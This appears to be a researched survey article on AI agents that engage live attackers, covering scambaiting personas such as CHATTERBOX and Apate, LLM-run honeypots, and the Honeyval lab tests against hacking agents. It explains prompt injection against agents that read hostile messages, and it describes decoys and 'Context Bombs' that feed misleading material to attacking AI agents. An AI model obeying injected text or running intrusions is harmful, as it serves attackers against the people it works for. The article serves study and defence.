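# AI agents that defend by talking with live attackers

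## What does it mean for an AI agent to talk with an attacker?

Most computer security tries to keep attackers away, for example by deleting scam emails or refusing connections. In a smaller branch of the field, defenders reply to scammers, or set up fake computers for intruders to find, and watch what they do. In the last few years, these defenders have begun to use AI agents to reply to attackers. Each agent uses a large language model (the kind of text-producing program behind ChatGPT) to read what an attacker sends and write a response. The attacker may be a person selling a fake investment, an intruder typing commands into what looks like a company server, or another program. An engagement is one continuous exchange between the agent and one attacker.

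Some defenders want only to waste the attacker's time. Others want to learn how the attack works or to get details they can act on, above all the bank account that a scammer tells victims to pay into. This is often a mule account, which belongs to someone the scammers have recruited to pass stolen money along, sometimes without that person knowing it is stolen. A bank that learns the account number can shut the account down.

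### Honeypots and their dilemma

The idea is older than language models. A honeypot is a decoy system that a defender sets up to watch how attackers behave. It has no legitimate users, so almost any activity on it is worth investigating, and the defender doesn't have to pick hostile activity out of innocent log entries. Defenders have used honeypots since at least the 1980s, according to *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a survey of honeypots that researchers have built with language models. Using them is now mainstream advice, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA is urging businesses to set up decoys and lures of this sort (Fadilpašić, 2026, *CISA urges business to deploy decoys, lures, and honeypots to catch hackers*).

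A honeypot's interaction level is how much real functionality it offers an attacker. A low-interaction honeypot is a small program that imitates a server's greeting and a few of its responses. A medium-interaction honeypot has some working functions, with restrictions. A high-interaction honeypot is generally a real system running real software that the attacker can exploit.

For decades this left operators with two flawed options. The simulated kind is safe because it gives an attacker little to take over, but attackers see through it by looking for default settings, missing files, and answers that come too slowly or never vary. This is called fingerprinting, and it is not hard to automate. One team that Bridges and colleagues cite wrote 20 signatures for the stock responses of open-source honeypots and found more than 19,000 such honeypots on the internet. The real kind is convincing but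 dangerous, because an intruder who takes control of it has a working machine from which to attack other people. Somebody also has to maintain and watch it the whole time.

Bridges and colleagues reviewed how systems built on language models had done against real attackers and found only incremental progress. These systems had seemed promising because a model trained on internet text can produce a plausible answer to a command that no programmer foresaw, with no real machine behind the answer for the intruder to seize. That would make them as cheap and safe as a simulation and nearly as convincing as a real machine. One problem is speed, because a model can take noticeably longer to answer than a computer would. A more basic problem is that a model can print a message that a file has downloaded when nothing has downloaded and no traffic has left the machine, and an attacker who controls the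 other end of the connection can tell.

### A victim, a computer, or a trap for another AI

The agent that plays a victim comes from scambaiting, the practice of posing as a victim to waste a scammer's time or obtain information. Hobbyists have done this by hand for years. The agent works under a persona, an invented identity with a name, an age and a life story, and writes emails, chats on messaging apps or speaks on the phone. For example, Daisy is a talking "granny" that the British phone company O2 built to keep scam callers on the line.

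The agent has to be patient, because the valuable information comes late. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) divides a scam conversation into stages: the scammer builds trust, introduces the story, asks for payment, and only then discloses where to send the money. Throughout, the scammer is judging whether the victim is genuine. A scammer who drops a real victim loses a payment, while one who carries on with a baiting agent may reveal a mule account to people who will report it. The agent's task is therefore mostly to keep the scammer talking until that disclosure, without being able to see how suspicious the scammer has become.

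An agent can also imitate a computer or an online service. The intruder types a command or sends a web request, and the model writes what a real machine would return. Most of this research concerns shell honeypots, which imitate the text interface administrators use to control a server, but others imitate databases, mail servers and websites. The replies need to be consistent rather than personable, so a file the intruder creates must still appear ten commands later.

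In the newest form, the attacker is also an AI. Hackers now use agents that explore a network and choose their own next step, and defenders plant material for those agents to read. The security company Tracebit's version, called Context Bombs, uses deceptive documents, false leads and laborious tasks to draw an attacking model into wasted work. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, from October 2026, tested nine such techniques against seven models. Attack success fell by as much as 91% and the cost of a successful attack rose 23-fold, according to Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*. The 91% is a best case, and it comes from a company that sells decoys. However, Chee (2026), in *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*, supports the general finding, reporting research by two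 other security firms, Horizon3 and Ensign InfoSecurity, in which AI models often fell for decoys. A decoy of this kind can simply be a document, with no language model in it.

The forms are starting to overlap. Satyam and colleagues describe scammers who have moved from generating messages automatically to using their own agents to run whole conversations, so a defending agent with an invented life story may well be talking to another agent.

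### One message, from arrival to log

Fairly ordinary software turns a scammer's message into a reply. Two papers from 2025 describe the design of such systems in enough detail to follow. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) evaluates an email platform over five months of use. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes CHATTERBOX, a research system from the University of California San Diego for talking with scammers who build trust over weeks.

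A scammer's message arrives in the persona's account, where a program collects it and puts it in a queue. CHATTERBOX then turns it into a standard record with the time, the platform and the text. Other models write descriptions of any photographs and transcribe any voice notes.

Next the software assembles the model's input from the operator's standing instructions, the persona, the conversation so far and the new message. The model itself retains nothing between replies, so anything the software leaves out of the input is unavailable for that reply.

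After the model drafts a reply, the system checks it. The models in CHATTERBOX sometimes wrote the scammer's next lines as well as their own, or commented on whether the message was appropriate, so the system requires a fixed format and tries again when a draft doesn't fit it. Simple rules also detect requests to move to a different app or send a picture. The system then holds the reply at a human checkpoint, where a person must approve it before the agent continues. Siadati and colleagues' platform put a human checkpoint before every message, even in the mode that used the model's words unaltered.

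Human review sometimes serves a purpose other than safety. *Anansi* (2026) describes a system for engaging job scammers by text message, WhatsApp and Telegram, in which a person steps in when the model's replies might look artificial to the scammer. This protects the deception but may do little to protect bystanders or the operator's own secrets. A claim that an agent has "a human in the loop" therefore doesn't establish which of these the human is there to protect.

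After approval, the system sends the reply through an email gateway or a messaging account, usually after a delay, then logs it and waits for the attacker to respond. The model needs the log as history for its next turn, and analysts study it afterwards.

An agent that impersonates a computer goes through much the same loop but must respond faster. Someone typing commands expects an answer almost at once, so a person can't approve each reply first. Several of the designs that Bridges and colleagues survey use a filter that gives stored answers to routine commands and passes only the unusual ones to the model.

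The weak point is the step where the software assembles the model's input. The operator's instructions and the attacker's message reach the model together as text, and the model cannot reliably tell which to obey. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing text in the input to make the model follow their instructions instead of the operator's. Every chatbot has this problem, but these agents are built to read messages from hostile strangers, while most chatbots have mostly well-meaning users.

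### Expose, affect, elicit

The usual terms for what a defender might gain come from Engage, a framework by MITRE, a US non-profit that does security research for the government. Engage starts from denial and deception. Denial means preventing or impairing what an attacker is trying to do. Deception means showing the attacker false things and concealing some true ones. MITRE's *A Practical Guide to Adversary Engagement* reserves the term adversary engagement for using the two together under a plan with stated goals and limits on acceptable risk, so deploying a honeypot without such a plan does not qualify.

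Three of the framework's goals concern the attacker directly. To expose is to find out that an attacker is there. A company might leave a false username and password on its network and watch for anyone who tries to use them, since no honest employee would. To affect is to make the attacker's work harder or its results less valuable, for example by slowing the connection over which an intruder is copying files, or by leaving contradictory documents so that the intruder cannot tell which to believe. To elicit is to learn how the attacker operates. MITRE did this by infecting its own decoy machines with malicious software and observing what followed. Nine such operations yielded an average of 40 new pieces of intelligence each, whereas MITRE says its earlier methods had yielded about two.

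An agent that plays a victim mainly serves to affect the attacker and to elicit information, and these aims can conflict. If the aim is to waste a scammer's time, the agent should delay any talk of payment for as long as possible. If the aim is to get a bank account number, it should reach that talk while the scammer still believes the victim is real. An operator who has not decided between these aims has no good way to judge whether an engagement went well or when it has served its purpose.

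MITRE also limits everything under "affect" to the defender's own network, and its guide rules out hacking back, which means acting on the attacker's systems. This limit is fairly clear for a decoy server but less clear for a scambaiting agent, whose conversations run through email and messaging services that belong to neither side.

### From Lenny to the current agents

People were automating scambaiting well before they could use language models for it. Anyone can transfer an unwanted call to Lenny, a recorded voice that sounds like a vague, amiable old man. *Using chatbots against voice spam* (Sahin, Relieu and Francillon, 2017) explains how it works. Lenny has 16 recordings, which play in a fixed order, each starting when the caller has been silent for about a second and a half. After the last one, the program repeats recordings 5 to 16 indefinitely. It has no speech recognition and doesn't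 understand anything the caller says. Even so, callers clearly recognised it as a machine in only 5% of the recorded calls, and the 487 calls that its operator had put on YouTube lasted an average of 9 minutes 43 seconds.

Those were the calls somebody thought worth publishing. Of the 19,402 calls in the server's full log, 78% ended within two minutes, many because the transfer had failed or no caller was on the line. Still, Lenny shows that holding an attacker's attention doesn't always take intelligence, since a script was often enough to occupy a salesman who was also following one.

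Re:scam did something similar for email. Netsafe (2017), New Zealand's online safety organisation, invited the public to forward scam emails, and the program replied to the scammers under one of several personas. It first removed the forwarder's personal details, according to RNZ's *New chat bot designed to scam online scammers* (2017), and kept replying until the scammer stopped. Netsafe advertised it as artificial intelligence, but Siadati and colleagues classify the original as a fixed-template system. When Netsafe (2024) relaunched it with newer AI, it said the first version had handled more than a million emails and taken up over five years of scammers' time, which comes to two or three minutes an email.

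Scripted replies stop working once attackers recognise them. One scambaiter in *Beyond the Prank* (2026), a study of people who bait scammers by hand, said of automated tools that scammers "catch on very quickly". A language model, by contrast, can vary what it says. In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, McKee and Noever of the American firm PeopleTec tried it out as a honeypot. In *Chatbots in a Honeypot World* (2023), they had it imitate Linux, Mac and Windows computers over ten tasks, from listing files to mapping a network, and judged the output believable. Bridges and colleagues think this was probably the first proposal of its kind. It was only a demonstration, in which McKee and Noever typed the attacker's commands themselves.

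Agents soon began talking with real attackers. By 2025 Siadati and colleagues had reported on thousands of email engagements, and *The Imitation Game* (2025) described chatbots that had engaged 53 sellers of illicit services across 98 Telegram groups. Talking with attackers is also a business in 2026, with banks and telecom firms among the customers. One company, Apate, has held 2.5 million conversations, according to Lacsina in *AI bots waste 17 years of scammers' time*.

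### Four ways it can go wrong

An agent can leak its own instructions, the fact that it is a decoy, or details about the organisation or real people behind it. An attacker can use prompt injection or ordinary persuasion to make it serve the attacker's ends. The agent can escalate the conflict, provoking retaliation or harming someone other than the attacker. It can also fail to disengage, as Lenny does by design, unless its operator has set gating criteria beforehand. These are conditions that require the operator to pause, change or end the engagement.

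## What have AI agents posing as victims learned from real scammers?

Researchers tested the early agents mostly on people pretending to be scammers, because real scammers are hard to study. *Puppeteer*, by Charnsethikul, Crotty and colleagues, reports what they believe was the first systematic test of a language model at scambaiting. They paid volunteers to try to get a victim's address, phone number and credit card details. Some volunteers posed as Amazon customer service, and others offered the victim a gift card as a prize. Nobody told the volunteers beforehand that the victim was a language model.

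The agent, also called Puppeteer, was trying to get the volunteers' addresses and phone numbers. A model with only a fixed instruction can drift from such a task or pursue it so persistently that the scammer notices, so Puppeteer tracks the conversation outside the model. One component classifies what the scammer writes, for instance as a refusal or an offer of help. Another records how much the scammer has revealed and chooses the model's next instruction, such as to ask for the missing half of an address or just to chat for a turn.

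Each version of the agent talked with 22 volunteers in each scenario. In the Amazon scenario, 16 of the 22 (73%) thought Puppeteer was human, compared with 12 for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model given a fixed instruction. In the gift card scenario, 14 thought Puppeteer was human, compared with 8 for GPT-3.5. Puppeteer got at least part of an address from 15 of the 22 (68%) in both scenarios, while GPT-3.5 got 12 addresses in one and 8 in the other. Charnsethikul and colleagues write that Puppeteer did better on every measure, but in the Amazon scenario it got 8 phone numbers and GPT-3.5 got 9. The groups were small, and the researchers did no statistical tests.

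A bigger limitation is that the volunteers lost nothing by answering. The researchers gave each of them an invented profile, including an address, and told them to stick to it. Even so, only 24 of the 30 addresses that Puppeteer collected matched the profiles, and only 15 were complete. A real scammer has more reason to be careful, because he could lose a mule account.

### Email scammers and their bank accounts

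Siadati and colleagues studied email exchanges between an AI agent and real scammers. The business that ran the email platform, which they do not name, gave them its message database under a confidentiality agreement. The business had collected scammers' addresses from other scambaiting platforms and from spam honeypots, which are mailboxes set up to catch junk mail. Because these addresses were already known to belong to scammers, the agent could write first, using one of ten identities.

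Over five months, the agent started 2,638 engagements, and the two sides exchanged 18,797 messages. Scammers answered 48.7% of the agent's first emails. About half of the addresses that produced no reply had already stopped working. In 466 engagements, the scammer disclosed an account for receiving money.

The standard measure of success here is the information disclosure rate, the share of engagements in which the scammer reveals sensitive details such as these:

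information disclosure rate = (engagements with a disclosure ÷ engagements counted) × 100

The disclosure rate depends on which engagements one counts. Dividing the 466 disclosures by all 2,638 engagements gives 17.66%. This figure is useful to a bank with a list of scam addresses, which could expect about 177 disclosures per thousand addresses. Leaving out the scammers who never answered gives 31.74%, a fairer measure of how well the agent converses, since it can't persuade someone who never replies. Siadati and colleagues use the higher figure in their abstract.

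However, their counts of answered and successful engagements are inconsistent. They report 1,285 answered engagements, but 466 successes out of 1,285 is 36.3%. Their success rate of 31.74% requires dividing by 1,468, the number of engagements left after subtracting the 1,170 they list as unanswered. In a later passage on conversation length, they report 1,599 answered engagements and 509 successes.

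| Engagements counted | With a disclosure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,638 (all opened) | 466 | 17.66% |
| 1,468 (all opened, minus 1,170 unanswered) | 466 | 31.74% |
| 1,599 (answered, in the passage on length) | 509 | 31.8% |
| 1,285 (answered, in the main results) | 466 | 36.3% |

An analysis of how long scammers stayed silent has only 33 successes among the 1,285, which doesn't match any of the other figures. Excluding that analysis, roughly a third of the scammers who answered disclosed an account. The figures aren't reliable to the decimal place, and the confidentiality agreement makes it hard for anyone else to recount.

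The mismatch also undermines one of the paper's smaller conclusions. The platform sent the model's replies unaltered for 120 days, and for another 34 days its staff could edit them first. Siadati and colleagues conclude that editing helped slightly, because 34.01% of the scammers who answered in the edited period disclosed an account, compared with 30.91% in the unedited period. But the 30.91% is correct only if the unedited period had 1,074 answered engagements, and they list 891 in their own summary. With 891, the rate is 37.3%, which means the model did better without human help.

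They also found that successful engagements averaged 23.4 messages, against 6.9 for the others, and they take this as evidence that persistence helps. They may be right, but a scammer who loses interest after four messages produces a short failure whatever the agent does, so the comparison doesn't establish that pressing on with a reluctant scammer would have produced an account.

Siadati and colleagues count 466 conversations with disclosures but do not report how many different accounts the scammers named. One gang could have given the same account several times. The business passed its findings to legal authorities and to financial institutions, through bodies such as FS-ISAC, where financial firms share warnings about threats. The paper has no figures for what happened next, such as how many of the accounts banks froze.

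### Scammers who take weeks

In advance-fee fraud, the scammer promises a large sum, such as an inheritance or a lottery prize, and asks for a smaller payment to release it. The pitch centers on this request, so it comes early. An agent that can keep an email exchange going for a dozen messages has a fair chance of reaching it. In Siadati and colleagues' data, the median disclosure came after eight messages.

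Other scammers spend weeks becoming the victim's friend or romantic partner before they mention an investment. This is called pig butchering, after the practice of fattening an animal before slaughter. Spokoyny and colleagues, who built CHATTERBOX to study it, cite an estimate that such scams took $75 billion between 2020 and 2024. Often the scammer talks about profitable trades until the victim asks to join in, without ever asking for money.

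An agent for these scams has to wait for the scammer to make contact. The San Diego team created 37 personas and gave them accounts on the social networks Truth Social and Bluesky. Scammers are also much harder to identify than they were for the email platform, which started from addresses that had already sent scams. A stranger who writes "hello" to a CHATTERBOX persona could be an honest person looking for company, so the researchers had a person approve the first ten exchanges with each stranger and ended any conversation that didn't look like a scam.

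The agent also has to remain the same person for weeks. In trials, the model wished scammers good morning in the evening and resumed conversations after several days' silence without apologising, so the software now gives it the persona's local time with every message. Scammers also send photographs and voice notes and expect a response. In 63.4% of conversations they asked to move to another app, most often WhatsApp, where the agent had to continue the conversation and remember everything said before. A system that answers a single email thread needs few of these abilities.

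In one trial conversation, the scammer opened by complimenting the persona's posts and asked on day five to move to WhatsApp or Telegram. Several days of small talk about meals and exercise followed, with photographs and a passing mention of bitcoin. On day 12, the scammer pressed the persona to install a trading app from outside the official app store. The scam used this fraudulent app to take the money, so an agent built only to collect bank account numbers could have talked for those 12 days and logged the conversation as a failure.

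Over seven weeks in July and August 2025, 4,725 scammer accounts contacted the personas, and the team engaged with 568 of them. The conversations averaged 44.3 messages over 7.8 days, and the longest had 487 messages over 46 days. The averages exclude conversations of fewer than ten turns, so they overstate how long a typical approach lasted.

Scammers rarely revealed payment details, and when they did, it was after a median of about 75 messages. More than half of the conversations ended well before that. Scammers gave a cryptocurrency address in 2.9% of conversations and an account on the payment service CashApp in 3.7%, which would be about 22 and 28 of the 765 conversations in the team's breakdown by platform. Both figures rose to 7.7% among conversations that moved to WhatsApp. Scammers revealed at least one lead of any kind, including web links, email addresses and phone numbers, in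 16.9% of conversations. This looks close to the email platform's 17.66%, but a link is often a much weaker lead than an account number.

CHATTERBOX was more productive for observing how these scammers work. Spokoyny and colleagues had a language model classify the scammers' persuasion techniques, and it found appeals to liking and shared feeling in 95.7% of conversations, claims of authority in 12.9%, and urgency or scarcity in 6.7%. The common advice to distrust anyone who rushes you or claims to be from the government would catch few of these scammers. Some complained about all the scammers online, apparently to make the victim less suspicious later. Others used "alaye", a word that Nigerian scammers use to recognise one another and avoid wasting time on a colleague, and the agent replied that it didn't know the word. One scammer sent the persona a request to improve a sentence, evidently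 meant for a chatbot, which suggests that some of them were using language models too.

The language model cost about $2 a day at its busiest, excluding the phones, the SIM cards and the time of the people who reviewed messages. Scammers sent 21,096 messages, about two thirds of the total, and the personas sent 10,480. In the email study, the scammers' messages were on average four times as long as the agent's. Both agents clearly drew a lot of effort from scammers, but these figures don't show whether that effort would otherwise have gone into robbing someone. Spokoyny and colleagues write that they evaluated whether the system was feasible, "rather than attacker outcomes".

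### Apate's figures

Apate works on a far larger scale than either research project, but nearly all the public figures about it come from the company. It grew out of research at Macquarie University in Sydney and dates from 2024. Phone companies divert suspicious calls to its agents, and Apate also maintains phone numbers that belong to no real customer, for scammers to find and call. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CommBank, 2025) says it receives the resulting intelligence in near real time.

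*IA cria bots ultra-realistas para enganar golpistas em chamadas* (Antonelli, 2026) reported that Apate was using about 350,000 bots by October 2026. These are probably invented identities rather than separate programs, since CommBank had described the service as thousands of "bot profiles". According to figures Lacsina relayed, Apate's 2.5 million conversations have taken up 17 years of scammers' time. The Chinese news report *澳洲公司派AI“卧底”主动被骗* (紫牛新闻, 2026) says Apate has also extracted more than 250,000 pieces of intelligence, such as bank accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and malicious websites. It adds that no independent party has fully audited the numbers. If they are right, Apate gets about one piece of intelligence for every ten conversations.

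Seventeen years spread across 2.5 million conversations is about 3.6 minutes each. An earlier trial with the Australian phone company TPG had a much lower average. *Apate.ai use case* (2025), a case study from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, reports that TPG diverted more than 280,000 calls and the agents wasted more than 100 days of scammers' time. That is about 31 seconds a call. The longest call lasted 54 minutes, so the great majority must have ended almost at once, as most of Lenny's did. Some of the shortest calls may have come from honest callers, whom the system is supposed to put back through within 20 seconds.

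An ordinary person also uses up some of a scammer's time before hanging up, so the 31-second average alone doesn't show what the agents add. That would require comparing their calls with scammers' calls to everyone else, and GSMA gives no such comparison. Lacsina reports that TPG had diverted nearly 590,000 calls by October 2026, but gives no comparison either.

### Does wasting scammers' time reduce fraud?

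The most widely repeated evidence that these agents reduce scam losses is a 76% fall in losses among CommBank's customers. 三立新聞網's *詐騙損失跌76％！AI裝受害者「浪費詐團17年」 騙子氣到罵髒話*, a Taiwanese news report, credits the whole fall to Apate's agents, but the figure doesn't support that claim. CommBank (2025) published it in a press release that covers other products and does not mention Apate. The figure compares the second half of the 2025 financial year with the first half of the 2023 financial year, when losses peaked. Macquarie University announced the Apate pilot only in late 2024, well after that peak. Starting the comparison at the peak also tends to make any later measure look more effective.

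More recently, CommBank's customer fraud losses fell by more than 20% between the first half of the 2025 financial year and the first half of 2026. CommBank (2026) attributes this partly to AI that monitors more than 20 million payments a day and to the roughly 40,000 warnings a day it sends through its app. It lists the partnership with Apate separately and gives no figure for it.

ANZ (2026), another large Australian bank, reported that its customers' scam losses were 24% lower between October 2025 and June 2026 than in the same months a year earlier, so improvements common to several banks could account for some of CommBank's progress. But national losses rose, from more than $2 billion in 2024, according to Startup Daily, to $2.2 billion in 2025, according to Consumer Action's *Wrong direction*. *Wrong direction*, a statement from consumer groups, also describes scammers shifting from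 phone calls and texts to contacting people online. Losses might have risen further without the agents, so the increase doesn't prove that they failed. Still, fewer scam calls on one phone network may not mean fewer victims, because scammers can go elsewhere.

The closest thing to a direct estimate is GSMA's figure of $7.6 million in losses prevented during the TPG trial. GSMA says the estimate is based on a method from Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre, but doesn't show the calculation. The figure works out to about $27 per diverted call and is less than half of one percent of a year's national losses. It is also hard to credit to the agents, because once TPG has identified a call as a likely scam, blocking it would protect the customer just as well. The conversation can add only the scammer's lost time and whatever the agent learns.

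Time a scammer spends talking to an agent is time not spent on real victims. Apate's founder, Dali Kaafar, had the idea after keeping a scammer on the phone for 44 minutes, during which the scammer could not call anyone else. The argument is strongest for phone calls, because a person can hold only one at a time, and weaker for messages. The scammers in Siadati and colleagues' study typically took over three hours to reply, so an email exchange that lasts ten days may take the scammer very little work. Spokoyny and colleagues point to evidence that much of the labour in pig butchering is forced, so an hour of a captive's time may cost the organisers almost nothing. Charnsethikul and colleagues acknowledge that a scammer who uses software to hold the conversation may not care about the delay, but answer that any resources their own system ties up still aren't earning the scammer money.

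Scale is also a problem. Seventeen years of continuous conversation is about 149,000 hours, or roughly 75 years of work for someone working 2,000 hours a year. Spread over the two years or more since Apate's founding, it would have kept fewer than 40 scammers fully occupied. That could still be worth doing if the agents are cheap enough, but it is hard to see it making a noticeable difference to a country that loses $2.2 billion a year.

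Gathering intelligence seems more promising than wasting scammers' time, because blocking one mule account protects everyone who would have paid into it. But this works only if the account is genuine and still in use, its details reach a bank that can act on them, and the bank acts before the scammers move to another account. CommBank reports that Apate's intelligence has helped generate alerts and blocks, but not how many. 紫牛新闻 reports that an unnamed Australian bank used the agents to disrupt 22 scam operations, but doesn't explain what disrupting one involved.

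None of these studies, companies or banks has shown that the agents led to fewer victims or lower losses. They count what the agents can record, mostly messages, hours and disclosures. A bank could publish better measures, such as how many of the accounts an agent reported to it were ones it didn't already know about, how many it froze, and how many of those it froze before a customer had sent them money.

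## What have AI-run decoy systems learned from intruders?

Intruders on a decoy computer reveal the commands they try, the files they look for and the software they want to install, but rarely anything as definite as a scammer's bank account. Defenders use these records to write detection rules and decide which weaknesses to fix first. An intruder who leaves after two commands reveals very little, so most of the research is about how long a decoy can keep one busy.

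### How the decoys work

The first designs passed every command straight to a language model. Bridges and colleagues found that later designs had converged on one architecture, in which a filter and some fixed code receive commands before the model does, and a store records what has happened so far.

The filter recognises the scripts of scanners, which are programs that send the same few requests to every address they can find, and keeps them away from the model. Without it, ordinary internet traffic could disable the decoy. Honeypots typically receive queries faster than the providers of commercial models accept them, according to a 2024 study by Guan, Cao and Zhu, as summarised by Bridges and colleagues. The filter also reduces the bill, whether or not anyone is deliberately trying to raise it.

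In *LLMHoney* (2025), Malhotra describes a decoy that uses fixed code to instantly return stored answers to simple, common commands, such as listing the files in a folder. This prevents the decoy from being slow or wrong about the things nearly every intruder checks first.

The model handles everything else, with some delay and some errors. Malhotra tried 13 models, most of them small enough to run on a laptop, on 138 Linux commands. The fastest model took half a second per command but made up output for 26% of the commands. The most reliable model made up output for 6% and took 3.6 seconds per command. The slowest took 13 seconds.

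*HoneyGPT* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) keeps its simulated machine consistent with a running list of changes. For each command, the model answers three questions: what the terminal should print, what has changed on the machine, and how serious the change is on a scale from 0 to 4. Reading a file scores 0 and deleting one scores 4. The software adds each change to the list and sends the list to the model with the next command. If an intruder writes a program, makes it executable and then runs it, the model needs the record of the first two steps to respond sensibly to the third.

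The transcript of a long session eventually exceeds what the model can take in. HoneyGPT then drops the lowest-scoring exchanges, and it lowers every score a little after each command so that older exchanges go first. It keeps the list of changes, but the model writes this list itself, so if it misjudges what a command did, the mistake can affect every later answer.

### The first field trials

Guan, Cao and Zhu put several decoys on the internet for three weeks. Most used language models, and one used only Cowrie, a popular conventional honeypot that imitates a Linux server with programmed responses. Scanners produced 99.2% of all activity. Excluding them, the average session lasted 5.83 commands on the best of the model-run decoys and 2.96 on Cowrie. The difference was statistically significant but amounts to fewer than three commands.

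HoneyGPT also ran alongside Cowrie. Bridges and colleagues describe a four-week comparison, while the 2024 version of Wang and colleagues' paper describes a three-month one. HoneyGPT had longer interactions than Cowrie and recorded six techniques that Cowrie did not. This is useful to whoever runs the decoy, but defenders already knew about all six, which are listed in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of known attack methods.

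A longer session can also be less informative than it looks. Wang and colleagues found that attackers usually leave when a command fails, for example because the decoy doesn't support a tool. An automated script will therefore run further on a decoy that answers more commands. This lets the operator see more of the script, which stops being useful once the same script has run many times.

### Who are these decoys for?

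Bridges and colleagues concluded from results like these that researchers had been testing their decoys on the wrong attackers. Their argument begins with a "data desert", in which field trials mostly record crude bots that run a fixed script. In two large datasets that Wang and colleagues examined, only 0.58% and 0.048% of connections led to a valid attack session after login. Subtle replies make no difference to bots like these, so paying for a model to write them is probably a waste. A conventional honeypot filled in advance with realistic files might do just as well for less money.

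Next, they argue that skilled people will see through any simulation. The evidence is mixed. In the first study of a model-run shell honeypot, 12 experts often failed to identify the simulated responses. In another, five graduate students graded more than 1,400 responses and found only 52% convincing. But the argument doesn't depend on how good the text is, because a skilled intruder will want to run a downloaded tool or open an interactive editor, and a model can only simulate these.

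The remaining attackers are themselves AI agents. Unlike bots, they can adapt to what they find. Every reply they read also costs their operator money. Bridges and colleagues call them the proper target.

This is partly an argument by elimination. Even if decoys are wasted on bots and don't fool experts, they might not fool agents either. The field data couldn't settle the question, because a short session might mean that the attacker had spotted the decoy or only that its script had ended. Bridges and colleagues therefore proposed testing decoys against AI attackers in a laboratory, where researchers could generate as many serious attacks as they needed.

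### Hacking agents in the laboratory

Seven months later, Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026), from ETH Zurich, Google and elsewhere, did roughly that in *Honeyval*. Their decoys imitated 16 web applications, including a login service, a forum and a shopping cart. They ran each decoy on one of five inexpensive models. For comparison, they also wrote a simple rule-based decoy for each application.

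The attackers were four AI agents. The researchers built two of them, using Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other two were commercial coding agents, Google's Gemini CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. Each agent had a goal, such as deleting a database table or changing the administrator's password. None could succeed against a decoy, because there was no database or password behind it. The researchers told the agents to give up if the goal proved impossible, and to report and leave any system they thought was a honeypot.

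Vero and colleagues ran two control tasks to help rule out misleading results. An agent might send a decoy a hundred requests only because it was bad at hacking, so they also had each agent attack working copies of the applications, some with a real vulnerability and some without. An agent might also spot a decoy only because the decoy couldn't do the application's ordinary job, so they ran each decoy through the application's normal tests. The decoys passed between 71% and 98% of these tests, depending on the model.

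On average, the agents sent 78.5 requests to a model-run decoy and 30.7 to a rule-based one. The gap varied a good deal between agents:

| Attacking agent | Success on real, vulnerable applications | Requests to rule-based decoys | Requests to model-run decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's agent on Gemini 3 Flash | 58.8% | 12.1 | 70.5 |
| Team's agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 19.4 | 62.6 |
| Gemini CLI | 88.8% | 51.4 | 85.3 |
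| Claude Code | 98.8% | 39.9 | 95.7 |

The model-run decoys held the weakest hacker almost six times as long as the rule-based ones did. They held the two commercial agents, which were much better at breaking into real applications, about 1.7 times as long for Gemini CLI and 2.4 times as long for Claude Code. The improvement is still large, but the average overstates it for the attackers that defenders have most reason to worry about.

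The agents identified the model-run decoys as honeypots in 24% of runs on average, and the rule-based decoys far more often. Gemini CLI flagged systems as honeypots most often, but in one test it flagged 33% of decoys and 26% of genuine applications, so its warnings did little to distinguish the two. The more capable decoy models were not clearly better at escaping detection, and a small open model did well.

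Vero and colleagues divided the attacking agent's cost by the decoy's. The ratio averaged 3.5, so the attacker typically paid more, though a few lopsided pairings can pull up an average of ratios. When the attacker ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap model, three of the five decoys cost more than it did, and the one on Claude Haiku 4.5 cost about three and a half times as much. An attacker can therefore reverse the cost advantage by choosing a cheaper model.

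Some of the experiments used Gemini CLI as the attacker to test money-saving features much like those in the common architecture. Without these features, Gemini CLI detected a decoy running on Gemini 3 Flash in 38% of runs. Fixed templates for routine responses made little difference, with detection at 41%. Reusing stored answers from earlier sessions raised detection to 59%. Leaving out the session history whenever a second model judged it unnecessary raised detection to 66%, and the decoy then passed only 61% of its normal tests instead of 97%. The attacking agents often said they suspected a honeypot because its replies contradicted earlier ones. An answer reused from another session can easily cause such a contradiction, so stored answers are safest for things that never change.

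Speed has a similar trade-off. The five main models took 3.3 to 13.7 seconds to reply, and the agents repeatedly cited slow responses as evidence of a decoy. A faster kind of model cut the delay to 0.6 seconds, and stored answers cut it to 0.2, but detection then rose from 50% to 79%.

Keeping an attacker longer can also make the decoy easier to recognise. When the researchers told the decoys to persuade attackers that the application was secure, the average number of requests rose from 78.5 to 101.9, but detection of the decoys also rose, from 24% to 45%. When they told the decoys to try prompt injection on the attacking agent, the attempts often failed and gave the decoy away. Some decoys also tried it on the harmless requests in the normal tests.

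Honeyval supports Bridges and colleagues on one important point, that capable agents spend a long time on simulated systems and usually fail to recognise them. It provides little evidence about the other two kinds of attacker, because it included no human experts or mass scanning. Its applications were also small, and the team built its own decoys. When Vero and colleagues adapted an existing open-source honeypot, Trapster, to the same task, Gemini CLI detected it in 99% of runs. The experiments revealed nothing new about attackers, because the researchers had chosen the attackers' goals. The researchers used the number of requests as a proxy for how much a defender could learn.

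### What turned up on the open internet

*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), a field study from later that year, shows that this can be a poor stand-in. The study used decoys that imitate Ollama, a program for running open language models on one's own hardware. People often leave Ollama servers open to the internet, and by default the software doesn't require a password. The decoys contained no language model and replied using fixed text and simple rules, such as one for working out sums.

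Four decoys ran for 84 days, from June to September 2026, two in a commercial cloud and two on a university network. They received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses. At each site, one decoy was very basic and the other remembered what a visitor had done. The basic pair received more than twice as many requests as the other pair, but from slightly fewer addresses. Much of the difference came from a handful of machines, one of which sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, so request counts alone are a poor measure of which design was better.

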